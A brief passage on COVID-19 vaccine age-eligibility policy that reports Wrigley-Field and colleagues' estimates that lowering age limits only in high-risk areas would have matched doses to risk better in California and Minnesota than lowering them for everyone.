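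Several states tried to help younger minority groups by lowering the age limit for everyone. Wrigley-Field and colleagues estimate that lowering it only in high-risk areas would have matched doses to risk 53% better in California and 88% better in Minnesota for the older age bands. A lower limit for everyone also makes many more people eligible than there are doses, and the first appointments often go to people with the most free time and the best internet connection.
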